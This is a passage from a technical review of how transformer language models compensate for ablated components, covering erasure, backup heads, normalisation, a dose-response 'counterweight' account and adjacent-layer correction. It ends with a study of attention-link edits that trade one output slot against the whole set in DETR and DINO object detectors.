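Here u is the input, x is an early component that normally equals u, and f is whatever a later component adds. The ablation sets x to 0. Two choices of f make this ablation invisible in the output:

- Erasure: f = −x
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

If u = 2, erasure gives an output of 2 − 2 = 0 in the intact model and 0 + 0 = 0 after the ablation. Self-repair gives 2 + 0 = 2 before and 0 + 2 = 2 after. In both cases the direct effect is −2 and the total effect is zero, so the ablation's effects don't distinguish the two mechanisms. They differ in the intact model, where the later component writes −2 if it is an eraser and nothing if it is a backup.

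In real models, later layers compensate for an ablation both by contributing more and by erasing less. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 of Chinchilla 7B, attention layer 20 increased its contribution, as a backup would. For ablations in early layers, changes in later attention layers made up most of the response. For ablations at layer 23, almost all of it came from MLPs erasing less. Together, the two effects restore 70% of the logit lost to an ablation in the middle layers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and attributes apparent repair to opposition already present before the ablation.

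A later component usually erases only part of what an earlier component wrote, which shrinks the effect of ablating the earlier one. If the later component removes more than the earlier one added (k > 1 in the two-component example), the ablation's effect reverses.

Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. They resample-ablated one head at a time and defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

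where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For a head with a positive direct effect, a value above that effect means that the ablation raised the correct token's logit. A negative value means that later components made the damage worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

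They found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, where this layer has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of head L30H8's contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. In the smaller models, these neurons mostly had negative contributions that became less negative after the ablation, which the paper calls anti-erasure.

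The neurons that repair an ablated head differ from one text to another, so the ones found on one prompt may not repair it on the next. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest. Rushing and Nanda also estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change slightly, and that these changes largely cancel out.

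### The final normalisation

Part of the compensation needs no learned component at all. The scale S by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream grows with the length of the vector, and a head that points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the vector longer. Removing the head usually makes S smaller, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. For a head with no attention or MLP components after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

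Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where S′ is the scale after the ablation. The first term is the boost to what remains, and the second is the head's lost contribution.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and zeroing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.05. The first term is +0.75 and the second is −0.525, so the logit rises by 0.225 even though the head contributed positively to it. A margin is affected much less because it is smaller than the logit. If the same head adds 0.5 to a margin of 3, the first term is only +0.15 and the second is still −0.525, so the margin falls by 0.375.

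Rushing and Nanda zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so no other head or MLP reads the head's output. On some tokens, the correct token's logit rose even though the head's direct effect was positive. For another head in that layer, they tested the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation shrank the final LayerNorm scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75% and resample ablation on 90.66%.

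They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on such tokens, averaged across many layers and models. To get a stable average, they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw shares were sometimes enormous. They acknowledge that the 30% could partly reflect normalisation outweighing the head's entire direct effect on about 30% of tokens. In that case, normalisation would fairly often reverse the sign of an ablation's effect on a single logit, rather than just slightly reducing the effect of every ablation.

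In later measurements of the margin, normalisation plays a smaller role. Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest copying heads from GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and measured 0.97 logits of total repair. Backups supplied 0.51 of this and suppression release 0.32, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. When they removed more than about 140 heads, normalisation slightly increased the damage. To check whether normalisation could explain the backups in GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues held the normalisation scale at its original values. The backups still grew in importance by about 80% as much as they did when the scale could change.

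### Parallel paths that hide each other

A model may also have two working routes to the same answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the example of two identical circuits that feed into an OR operation. Someone who ablates one component at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the behaviour is lost only when both are removed. The redundancy in this example can completely hide an ablation's effect, but it can't improve the output.

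A backup that is silent in the intact model is even harder to find. Suppose it writes max(0, 1 − a), where a is the main component's output and normally equals 2. The backup writes 1 if the main component is ablated and a drops to 0. In the intact model, however, it writes 0, small changes in its input don't affect its output, and deleting it has no effect. The same is true of a neuron that never does anything. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on one component's activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a perfectly silent backup of this kind from an irrelevant component.

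Gong and colleagues instead ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. On the name-finishing task, this identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best gradient method applied to the intact model. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the original researchers chose those eight heads for their direct effect after the name movers were removed. A control is more convincing: when Gong and colleagues first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

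The ranking is a weaker signal of repair outside this task. It agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 tests across four kinds of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

Comparing joint and separate removals helps show how parts depend on each other. If two parts can compensate for each other, removing both does more damage than the separate removals added together. In GPT-2 small, removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing them separately did in total. If two parts work in sequence, removing either one disrupts the whole sequence, so the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect.

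*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports both patterns for induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. In GPT-2 large, mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads had an effect of only 3.6% on the paper's measure, while removing their whole group of 184 heads had an effect of 108.5%. GPT-2 medium was similar, with an effect of 4.7% for its five strongest heads. That looks like redundancy, although removing random sets of 184 heads from GPT-2 large also had an effect of 20–24%. In four other models, the five heads mattered on their own, and the separate effects of removing them and removing the rest of the group added up to well over the effect of removing the whole group, as they would if the heads worked in a chain. Rushing and Nanda had remarked, without a systematic test, that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, but the results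 for the two larger GPT-2 models suggest that this doesn't hold everywhere.

### How often the output improves

In GPT-2 small, and past layer 13 in Chinchilla 7B, removing components that supported the correct answer still lowered its score on average, but results on individual tokens are much less consistent. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of several heads in Pythia-410M. On some tokens, the repair was far larger than the head's direct effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For L20H14, a head with sizeable direct effects, the direct effect did not clearly correlate with the change in the logit. They don't report the share of tokens on which the sign reversed.

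Gupta and colleagues provide the strongest evidence of reversal on average. In each of six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order, they zeroed enough of the heads that copy the right name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 from the margin. They then measured the result on 2,000 new name-finishing prompts. In the table, a positive change means the margin improved. The last column, the share restored, is the average k for this intervention.

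| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in margin | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | +0.067 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | +0.226 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | +0.027 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | −0.476 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | −0.561 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | −0.581 | 32% |

Ablating heads that directly supported the right answer slightly improved the three smaller models' performance on the task. The gain at 410M and 1.4B is small enough to call full cancellation. The 1B model is the clearest case of a reversal.

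Gupta and colleagues then blocked parts of the response to find its cause. When they held the main backup head at its original output in the 1B model, the margin still ended up 0.125 above normal. When they also froze the two copy-suppression heads, the margin fell by 0.815, slightly more than the contribution they had removed. The response therefore came mainly from the release of suppression, not normalisation.

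The larger models have less suppression to release. In the 12B model it is about 0.2 logits, or 5% of the margin, compared with 25% in the 410M model. This fits what McDougall and colleagues found in Llama-2 7B and 13B, where copy-suppression heads exist but are weaker, and heads don't divide cleanly into positive and negative on the name-finishing task.

The larger Pythia models still have backups. In the 12B model, freezing the most responsive ones increased the damage by about 0.30 logits, even though the net change in the contributions of all remaining attention heads was only 0.07. Gupta and colleagues suggest that helpful and harmful changes partly cancel when the response is spread over many heads, but they haven't tested this.

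These results are not enough to conclude that sign reversals disappear with scale. There is only one training run per model size, and the share restored drops abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B instead of declining steadily. After ablations in its middle layers, Chinchilla 7B restored more than twice the share that Pythia-6.9B did, although McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla by removing whole layers and used a different task.

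Whether the model cancels or reverses an effect also depends on the kind of damage. Gupta and colleagues also damaged the copying heads by quantisation, which stores their weights at lower precision and leaves the heads running. In Pythia-410M, the margin then fell by only 55% of the lost direct contribution, so the model cancelled part of the effect. When they zeroed heads on the same task to remove a similar contribution, about 0.5 logits, the margin rose. The comparison isn't exact because the two interventions affected different numbers of heads.

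## Is the compensation a response to damage, or was it there before?

Researchers disagree about how a later component compensates for an ablation. On the reactive account, the component did little or nothing in the intact model and became active when its input changed. On the standing account, it was already responding to the earlier component, usually by counteracting it, and the ablation removed what it was counteracting.

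Whether the compensation was there before the damage affects how well researchers can predict the effect of an ablation. A standing response exists in the intact model, so a researcher could weaken the earlier component slightly, measure how the later ones respond, and predict the effect of a full ablation, including its sign. A purely reactive component can't be detected this way, as Gong and colleagues' proof about silent backups shows.

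An ordinary ablation can't show whether the compensation is a response to damage or was there before, because it compares only the intact model with the ablated one. Suppose a later component adds 0 to the margin in the intact model and 1 after an earlier component is ablated. Its contribution may rise steadily as the earlier component is weakened, or it may stay at 0 up to some threshold and then jump. With the earlier component at half strength, the later one would add 0.5 in the first case and might still add 0 in the second.

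McGrath and colleagues saw signs of both kinds of response in Chinchilla 7B, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is too noisy to have a single clear mechanism. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu argue that self-repair does have such a mechanism, in which later components respond to an earlier component with the same strength before and after the ablation.

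### From an ablation to a dose

Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models short factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the attribute it asserted. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it judged both statements correctly, 478 to 598 per model, and measured the margin between the "true" and "false" answers.

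The components were chosen from the weights alone, before any interventions were run. Most were single MLP neurons whose output vector raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". In each model, one or two of these neurons, called the core, were found to support the right answer on both true and false statements. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner statement lowered the margin, summed over true and false statements, by 53–57%.

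Replacing every activation with its value from the partner would change the summed margin by 200% on the same scale, because it would turn each statement into the other and make the margin equally large in the wrong direction. The core therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the difference between a true statement and its false partner.

The next step is to vary the core's signal gradually. Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on the statement in the prompt, and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m for the average of the two and Δ for a(x′) − a(x), the intervention sets the neuron to

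a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, and at λ = −1 it takes the partner's value. At λ = 0 it takes the same value for both statements, so it carries no information about which is true. If the activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its partner, then m = 3, Δ = −4, and a dose of ½ sets the neuron to 4. Zero ablation would amount to a dose of −1.5, which is beyond the partner's value.

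To see how a later component r responds, Ahmad and colleagues place a second intervention inside the first:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core at dose λ, and record the margin for the right answer.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at dose λ, and store r's activation.
3. Repeat the run on the original statement with the core at dose λ, but give r the stored activation, and record the margin again.

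r's contribution, E(λ), is the margin in step 1 minus the margin in step 3. It is positive if r supports the right answer and negative if r opposes it. Both runs have the core at the same dose, so the damage from the dose itself cancels out. At λ = 1, the procedure reduces to ordinary activation patching.

The proposed law is that the contribution changes linearly with the dose:

E(λ) = own + γλ

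Here "own" is r's contribution when the core carries no information, so this contribution must come from other routes through the model. The slope γ measures how r's contribution changes with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues call r a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative. They fit separate values of "own" for true and false statements but use the same slope for both.

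### One neuron in numbers

Neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral-7B raises the logit of "false", but it activates more on true statements than on false ones, so it opposes the right answer on both kinds of statement. Averaged over both kinds, the fitted values are own = −0.39 and γ = −0.40.

| Dose λ | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured, true statements | Measured, false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
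| 1 | −0.79 | −0.77 | −0.75 |
| −1 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.09 | +1.24 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.49 | +1.75 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 | +1.73 |

At λ = 0, the line gives −0.39. Removing the core's information therefore halves the neuron's opposition to the right answer, and an ablation study would count the rise of 0.40 as compensation. But the neuron still opposes the right answer at that point. It gives that answer substantial support only when the core carries a stronger wrong signal than it ever would naturally.

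The linear prediction also fails at these extreme doses. The response is steeper than predicted at λ = −3 and has stopped growing by λ = −7. Ahmad and colleagues do not claim that the law holds beyond λ = −1, and for most of the directions they tested, the response departs from a straight line somewhere past that dose.

### What the four models show

The core can influence 81 of the selected directions, and 68 of these responded reliably to the dose. The held-out R² is the share of variance that the fitted lines explained at doses left out of the fit.

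| Model | Directions tested | Reliable slope | Counterweights | Relays | Held-out R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 19 | 11 | 8 | 0.65 |
| All | 81 | 68 | 52 | 16 | |

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of 81 directions as following the law because their slopes differ reliably from zero, which doesn't require the response to be linear. The evidence for linearity comes from the held-out test, in which they fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then predicted the response at ½ and −½.

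The line's predictions were accurate enough to be evidence against a threshold that most components cross at about the same dose. Joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the line's error, so the responses are slightly curved rather than exactly linear. The line failed for one of Mistral's strongest counterweights, where it predicted responses at the new doses no better than the component's average would have.

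The held-out values are also averages over hundreds of statements, so they could rise smoothly even if the component jumped from idle to active at a different dose on each statement. Ruling this out would require dose curves for individual statements.

Evidence from the intact models supports the standing account more directly, because many counterweights lowered the margin before anyone changed the core. The strongest ones also did so in the pretrained versions of the same models, so instruction tuning didn't create them. The response also occurs under interventions other than swapping activations. Ahmad and colleagues compared 31 directions under the swap, a separately trained perturbation and a combination of the two, and 15 came to support the right answer on both kinds of statement under all three.

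Some counterweights would look just like backups in an ablation study. Mistral's neuron 4907 in layer 24 has own = +0.095 and γ = −0.093, so it contributes almost nothing in the intact model. With the core at λ = −1, the line puts its contribution at about +0.19. The intermediate doses suggest that the core had been suppressing this contribution, which rose steadily as the core's signal faded. Someone who saw only the intact model and λ = −1 would conclude that an idle neuron had switched on.

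A counterweight only has to contribute less when the core's signal is stronger. It need not oppose the right answer. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, because a later component that an earlier one constantly suppresses fits both "backup" and "standing response". The substantive question is whether even a small change to the earlier component produces a small response in the later one.

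Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the strength of that response without running the model. They compared the core's output vector with the weights that each later direction uses to read the residual stream, and scored each match relative to those of 2,000 random components in the same layer. The rank correlation between this score and the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

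The score doesn't give the sign of γ, which a researcher would need to tell compensation from reinforcement. It also correlates about as strongly with a component's contribution in the intact model, so it may pick out components that matter for the task in general rather than specifically those that compensate.

When Ahmad and colleagues swapped the core, the margin fell in all four models, so none showed a sign reversal. The slopes don't give k for the core as a whole, because only directions with readable labels were tested, and these can be weak. Llama's strongest counterweight has a slope of −0.03, while swapping the core lowered that model's margin by about 2 logits per statement. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays depends on the same selection, so it is weak evidence of the balance in a whole network. The main experiment also covers just one task, with the answer read at one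 token.

### The name-finishing heads again

A second test used a task and components that other researchers had chosen. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues took two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, as the core and paired each prompt with a version that swapped the two names. Of the ten heads in the published circuit that are in later layers, seven follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

The copy-suppression head L10H7 has the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by the backup head L11H2, at −0.13. *Interpretability in the Wild* had classed five of the seven heads as backups.

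Gong and colleagues found that the backups as a group support the right name in the intact model rather than oppose it. They fit the pattern of Mistral's neuron 4907, in which the core suppresses a potentially useful component. This agrees with what McDougall and colleagues inferred from the weights. In the dose experiment, the slopes had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the heads' query weights, which help determine where a head attends. The key and value weights showed no such relationship.

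Two of the other three heads, both published backups, barely responded to the dose. The response of the third, L11H10, the second negative name mover, curved down and then up. When Ahmad and colleagues dosed L10H7 together with the core, L11H10's response became almost straight, which suggests that much of the core's signal reaches L11H10 through L10H7.

The count of seven depends somewhat on how the analysis is done. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the later heads lost significance, and a head in layer 8 gained it even though the dose can't change that head's activation. With a different reference run, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

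### Layers that partly undo the one before

Opposition between components also appears when a model processes ordinary text with no intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared the vector that each layer adds to the residual stream with the vector that the next layer adds. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

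Over roughly 100,000 tokens, the average cosine for adjacent layers was about −0.2. For two vectors of equal length, this means the second removes a fifth of the first. Random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. For layers further apart, the average cosine was not negative.

The pattern appeared in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2) and was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They attribute most of the opposition to the MLPs, whose outputs tend to point against both the attention output just before them and the previous layer's MLP output. Attention outputs in different layers mostly agree.

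Models acquire the pattern during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and then strengthened and spread.

A negative cosine doesn't prove that one layer responds to another, since both could be reacting to something earlier. So Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's contribution to the next layer's input by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer wrote against it, and the relationship was nearly linear.

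When they removed the contribution entirely, the cosine turned positive in many cases, meaning that the next layer wrote in the direction of what was missing. A fixed linear response can produce this change of sign without a repair mechanism switching on. Suppose the next layer always writes +1 in some direction and subtracts 1.5 times whatever the previous layer wrote there. Its output is −0.5 when the previous layer writes 1, and +1 when the previous layer writes nothing. Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether a separate repair mechanism contributes, and they caution that such extreme changes put the model in states it never normally reaches.

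The next layer corrects only some directions of the previous layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues used the next layer's derivatives to estimate how it responds to small additions along the main directions of that output. The responses clustered around −1, which means the next layer removes the addition completely, and around +0.5, which means it reinforces the addition. In the two-component example, these responses correspond to k values of about 1 and −0.5. A k of 1 would cancel an ablation's effect along that direction without reversing it.

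They suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context, removes the unsuitable ones, but they haven't tested this. They also measured vectors inside the model, not its output. A cosine gives every direction equal weight, including those that hardly affect the next token, so a cosine of −0.2 doesn't mean that later layers cancel a fifth of a component's effect on the margin.

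### Results that seem to conflict

Ahmad and colleagues found that the final normalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution, whereas Rushing and Nanda estimated that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. The 4.5% comes from three strong counterweights, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, at the most extreme dose. Within the natural range, the figure was never above 0.6%.

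The estimates are compatible because they come from different interventions and measure different quantities. Rushing and Nanda deleted a head's normal output, which tends to shorten the residual stream. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the core's signal with an opposing one, and in several cases the stream became longer. They accept that their low figure doesn't apply to deletions.

The readout also differs. Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of one token, which is much more sensitive to a change of scale than a margin is. If both explanations are right, normalisation's share of the repair should fall in between when heads are deleted and a margin is measured. Gupta and colleagues did this in GPT-2 XL, and in their results normalisation accounted for about 14% of the total repair. This is only a rough check, because the model and the choice of heads also differ. A proper comparison would delete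 and swap the same components on the same text, first with normalisation free and then with it fixed.

GPT-2 has the best-known examples of self-repair but no adjacent-layer correction. The most likely explanation is that these are separate phenomena. A few heads can oppose each other on one task without making the total outputs of their layers point in opposite directions on ordinary text.

The positions of the counterweights support this. The example counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature in their four models are at least three layers after the nearest core neuron, and 11 layers after it in Mistral. Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition on average at such distances. So although adjacent-layer correction shows that models routinely undo some of their own computation, it can't be the general cause of self-repair.

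Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain why GPT-2 and Phi lack the correction, because both families have dropout in their designs. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda's finding that the neurons doing the repair vary from text to text is the hardest result to fit into the standing account. If every later component had a fixed slope and responded to the same dose, a larger dose would increase all their responses in proportion, and the same components would always respond most strongly.

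Varying doses can't explain why the order changes. It may change because the slopes depend on context, even if they are stable within a task. A neuron that counteracts a head in factual statements may not respond to the same head in code, because other inputs have switched the neuron off. The law could then hold on each task separately while repair on mixed text still looked noisy, and a slope measured on one set of prompts would not predict the effect of an ablation on another.

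Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is uncoupled from the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. A small dose would miss such a component. But their evidence supports standing responses in most of the components they tested, and on those tasks a small dose should reveal the direction of the response in advance.

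## Can an edit improve one output slot and worsen the whole set of outputs?

Most of the experiments so far scored one answer at one token, but an object detector gives many answers at once. *Local Gains and Fixed-Assignment Set Losses in Shared Set Decoders*, a preprint by Ze Zhang and Yang Zhang, most directly tests whether improving one answer can harm the rest. They cut one attention link in two trained detectors and found that the output at the link's receiving end improved on average, but the average quality of the whole set fell slightly.

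Zhang and Zhang made the local measurement at one slot of the model's final output, after every later layer had responded, so it isn't a direct effect. In their study, a sign reversal means that an edit improves one output but worsens the set that contains it, or the reverse.

### How a detector with object queries works

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. Many detectors produce a large number of overlapping boxes and then remove near-duplicates in a separate step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). NMS keeps the most confident box and discards others that overlap it too much. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR (detection transformer), which doesn't need this step.

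DETR converts the image into a grid of feature vectors. Its decoder starts with 100 object queries, which are learned vectors that are the same for every image. *MDETR* (2021) describes them as slots for the model to fill with objects. In each of the decoder's six layers, the queries attend to one another (self-attention) and to the image features (cross-attention), and then pass separately through a small feedforward network. After the last layer, each query outputs a box and a label, which can be "no object". For an image with three objects, the ideal output is three labelled boxes and 97 "no object" predictions.

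Training requires a rule for assigning objects to queries. DETR gives every pairing of a query with a real object a mismatch score, which is low if the query gives the right label a high probability and its box fits well. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total score. Training pushes each matched query towards its object and every unmatched query towards "no object". If two queries put a good box around the same dog, only one gets the dog as its target. *Beyond Hungarian* (Qiu, Li and Long, 2026) proposes a way to train such detectors without explicit matching, but both detectors in Zhang and Zhang's study were trained with it.

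Inside the decoder, information about one query's detection can reach another query only through self-attention. Carion and colleagues found evidence of this when they applied NMS to the output of each decoder layer. NMS improved the first layer's average precision (AP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, because that layer often predicted more than one box for the same object. The benefit shrank in later layers, and in the last ones NMS slightly lowered AP by deleting correct boxes.

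*Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) reports that DETR typically gives one query per object a well-calibrated confidence and pushes the confidence of the unmatched queries close to zero, although their boxes remain accurate. One object can therefore have several accurate boxes, only one of which has high confidence.

### The link that was cut

The first detector is a DETR model. The second is a DINO model, a later design (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *DINO*, 2022) with 900 queries whose starting boxes depend on the image. On COCO, a standard set of labelled photographs, the published version of DETR scores 42.0 AP after 500 passes through the training data, and the published version of DINO scores 49.0 AP after 12.

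Zhang and Zhang started with 1,500 images from another dataset, Open Images, and used a fixed pseudo-random rule to choose one labelled object in each. They scored every query on that object with

quality = class score × IoU

where the class score is the probability that the query gives the object's true label. IoU (intersection over union) is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. A query with a class score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 has a quality of 0.72.

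The leader is the highest-quality query among those with an IoU of at least 0.30, and the competitor is the second highest. Their boxes are usually on the same object. The intervention stops the competitor from attending to the leader at decoder layer 3 by setting that attention score to minus infinity in every head. The softmax then gives the leader zero weight and rescales the competitor's other weights to sum to 1. For example, weights of 0.5 on the leader, 0.3 on a second query and 0.2 on a third would become 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

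For comparison, Zhang and Zhang made a control edit that cut the leader's link to a different query. Among queries whose boxes barely overlap the chosen object (IoU below 0.05), they took the one most similar to the competitor in its class score, the length of its internal vector and how strongly it attends to the leader. They chose all of these queries using only the unedited model's behaviour.

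Every result applies only to the 710 of the 1,500 images in which both detectors had a suitable leader, competitor and control. This excludes images in which no second query had a reasonable box on the chosen object, so competition between queries was possible in all 710. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how often a randomly chosen attention link would behave this way.

### Four steps from one slot to the whole set

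To score a whole image, Zhang and Zhang match predictions to real objects with the Hungarian algorithm, this time maximising total quality. The image's utility is the average quality of the matched predictions, counting any unmatched object as zero. They use the matching only for measurement, since a detector in normal use doesn't have the true objects.

They then move from the control run to the target run in stages:

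- U0 is the utility of the control run under its own best matching.
- U1 replaces only the competitor's prediction with the one from the target run.
- U2 takes every prediction from the target run but keeps the control run's matching.
- U3 matches the target run's predictions afresh.
- U4 applies the detector's own rule for selecting final outputs before matching.

The differences between successive stages are the focal effect (U1 − U0), spillover (U2 − U1), matching (U3 − U2) and selection (U4 − U3). Zhang and Zhang call U2 − U0 the fixed-assignment effect and U3 − U0 the rematched effect.

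An invented image with a dog and a cat shows how the stages can give conflicting results. Queries 1 and 2 each have a box on the dog, and query 3 has one on the cat. In the control run, the matching assigns the dog to query 1 and the cat to query 3, and leaves query 2 unassigned. Each cell gives a query's quality in the control run, then in the target run.

| Query | Assigned to | First case | Second case |
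|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the leader | dog | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| 2, the competitor | nothing | 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.71 → 0.81 |
| 3 | cat | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.69 |

The competitor gains 0.10 in both cases, and the assigned queries lose a little. The utilities are:

| Stage | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| U0 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| U1 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| U2 | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| U3 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

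U1 equals U0 because the competitor's improvement doesn't count while it isn't assigned to anything. U2 then falls by 0.015 because of the small losses at queries 1 and 3. In the first case, rematching changes nothing because query 1 is still the best match for the dog. In the second case, query 2 is now the better match, and assigning the dog to it recovers the whole loss. If the detector's selection rule keeps all three predictions, U4 equals U3.

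In this example, no later component cancels the local gain, which remains in the final output. Unlike the k > 1 reversals in language models, this reversal occurs because the score does not count the query that improved.

### What happened in the two detectors

The table gives the target run minus the control run, averaged over the 710 images. The ranges are 95% intervals that Zhang and Zhang widened to allow for several comparisons. "Native" is the effect on the set of outputs after the detector applies its own selection rule.

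| Effect | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Local (competitor's quality) | +0.096 (0.070 to 0.121) | +0.037 (0.031 to 0.043) |
| Fixed assignment | −0.0057 (−0.0109 to −0.0006) | −0.0088 (−0.0131 to −0.0045) |
| Rematched | −0.0016 (−0.0045 to +0.0014) | −0.0074 (−0.0109 to −0.0040) |
| Native | −0.0017 (−0.0047 to +0.0014) | −0.0074 (−0.0109 to −0.0040) |

In both detectors, the competitor improved and the set of outputs got worse under the original matching. The local gain is a much larger number than the loss, but the two are on different scales because the gain is for one query and utility is averaged over all the objects in the image. In an image with five objects, a loss of 0.0088 per object adds up to 0.044, which is more than DINO's average local gain.

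Rematching recovers about 73% of DETR's average loss, and the interval for the remaining loss includes zero. In DINO, rematching recovers only 16%, and a clear loss remains. Applying the detectors' own selection rules makes almost no further difference.

The rematched effect is the fairer test of whether the set got worse. Fixed assignment scores the target run using the matching that is best for the control run. If an edit only made two queries swap objects, the set of boxes would be just as good, but the fixed-assignment score would drop sharply. Rematching never lowers the target run's score, so the fixed-assignment effect is always at least as negative as the rematched one. With rematching, the evidence that the whole set got worse is good in DINO and weak in DETR.

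Zhang and Zhang also counted the images in which the competitor's quality improved while the quality of the best prediction assigned to the same object (which would usually be the leader's) got worse. This happened in 302 of 710 images for DETR (43%) and 460 for DINO (65%). When they used the rematched utility of the whole image instead of the assigned prediction's quality, the counts were 285 and 433.

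These counts show that averaging over different images doesn't fully explain the disagreement. But a reversal counted if both changes exceeded 0.0001, so many of the reversals could be tiny. DETR's 43% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each sign occurred separately. If the competitor improved in nine images out of ten and the assigned prediction was equally likely to rise or fall, the competitor would improve while the assigned prediction worsened in 45% of images, even if the two changes were unrelated. DINO's 65% is more informative, because the assigned prediction must have worsened in well over half of all the images.

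The control edit acts on a different query, so a negative difference in utility could mean either that the target edit worsened the set of outputs or that the control edit improved it. The main results don't distinguish between these possibilities. The local effect is less ambiguous because the control edit doesn't directly act on the competitor.

### Utility is not detection accuracy

Zhang and Zhang stress that their utility isn't average precision (AP) and that they haven't shown that the edit makes either model a worse detector. The two scores treat duplicates differently. AP ranks predictions by confidence and counts at most one box per object as correct, so a confident second box on the same dog is an error. Utility ignores unassigned predictions, so adding more of them can never lower it.

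*MDS-DETR* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how large the difference can be. It trained the first five decoder layers of a detector to put several queries on each object and the sixth to leave only one. The fifth layer's raw output scored 11.4 AP, and the same output scored 49.7 after NMS removed the duplicates. The raw output's utility would be at least as high as the filtered output's, because filtering only removes candidates for the matching.

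This also makes it unclear whether the local gain is an improvement. The competitor's prediction describes the object better, but if the leader has already detected that object, the competitor may just be a duplicate with higher confidence. AP could then fall even in images where utility stays the same. The edit might equally change the ranking of predictions too little to affect AP. Zhang and Zhang didn't measure AP.

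### A gentler edit and the follow-up tests

Deleting an attention weight by setting it to zero makes the competitor read more from every other query. Zhang and Zhang therefore tried an edit that exchanges the competitor's weight on the leader with its weight on an unrelated query after the softmax, leaving all other weights unchanged. If the two weights are 0.30 and 0.02, a full exchange makes them 0.02 and 0.30. Zhang and Zhang paired each deletion with the most similar available strength of this exchange, judged by the change in attention weight and in the information the competitor immediately received.

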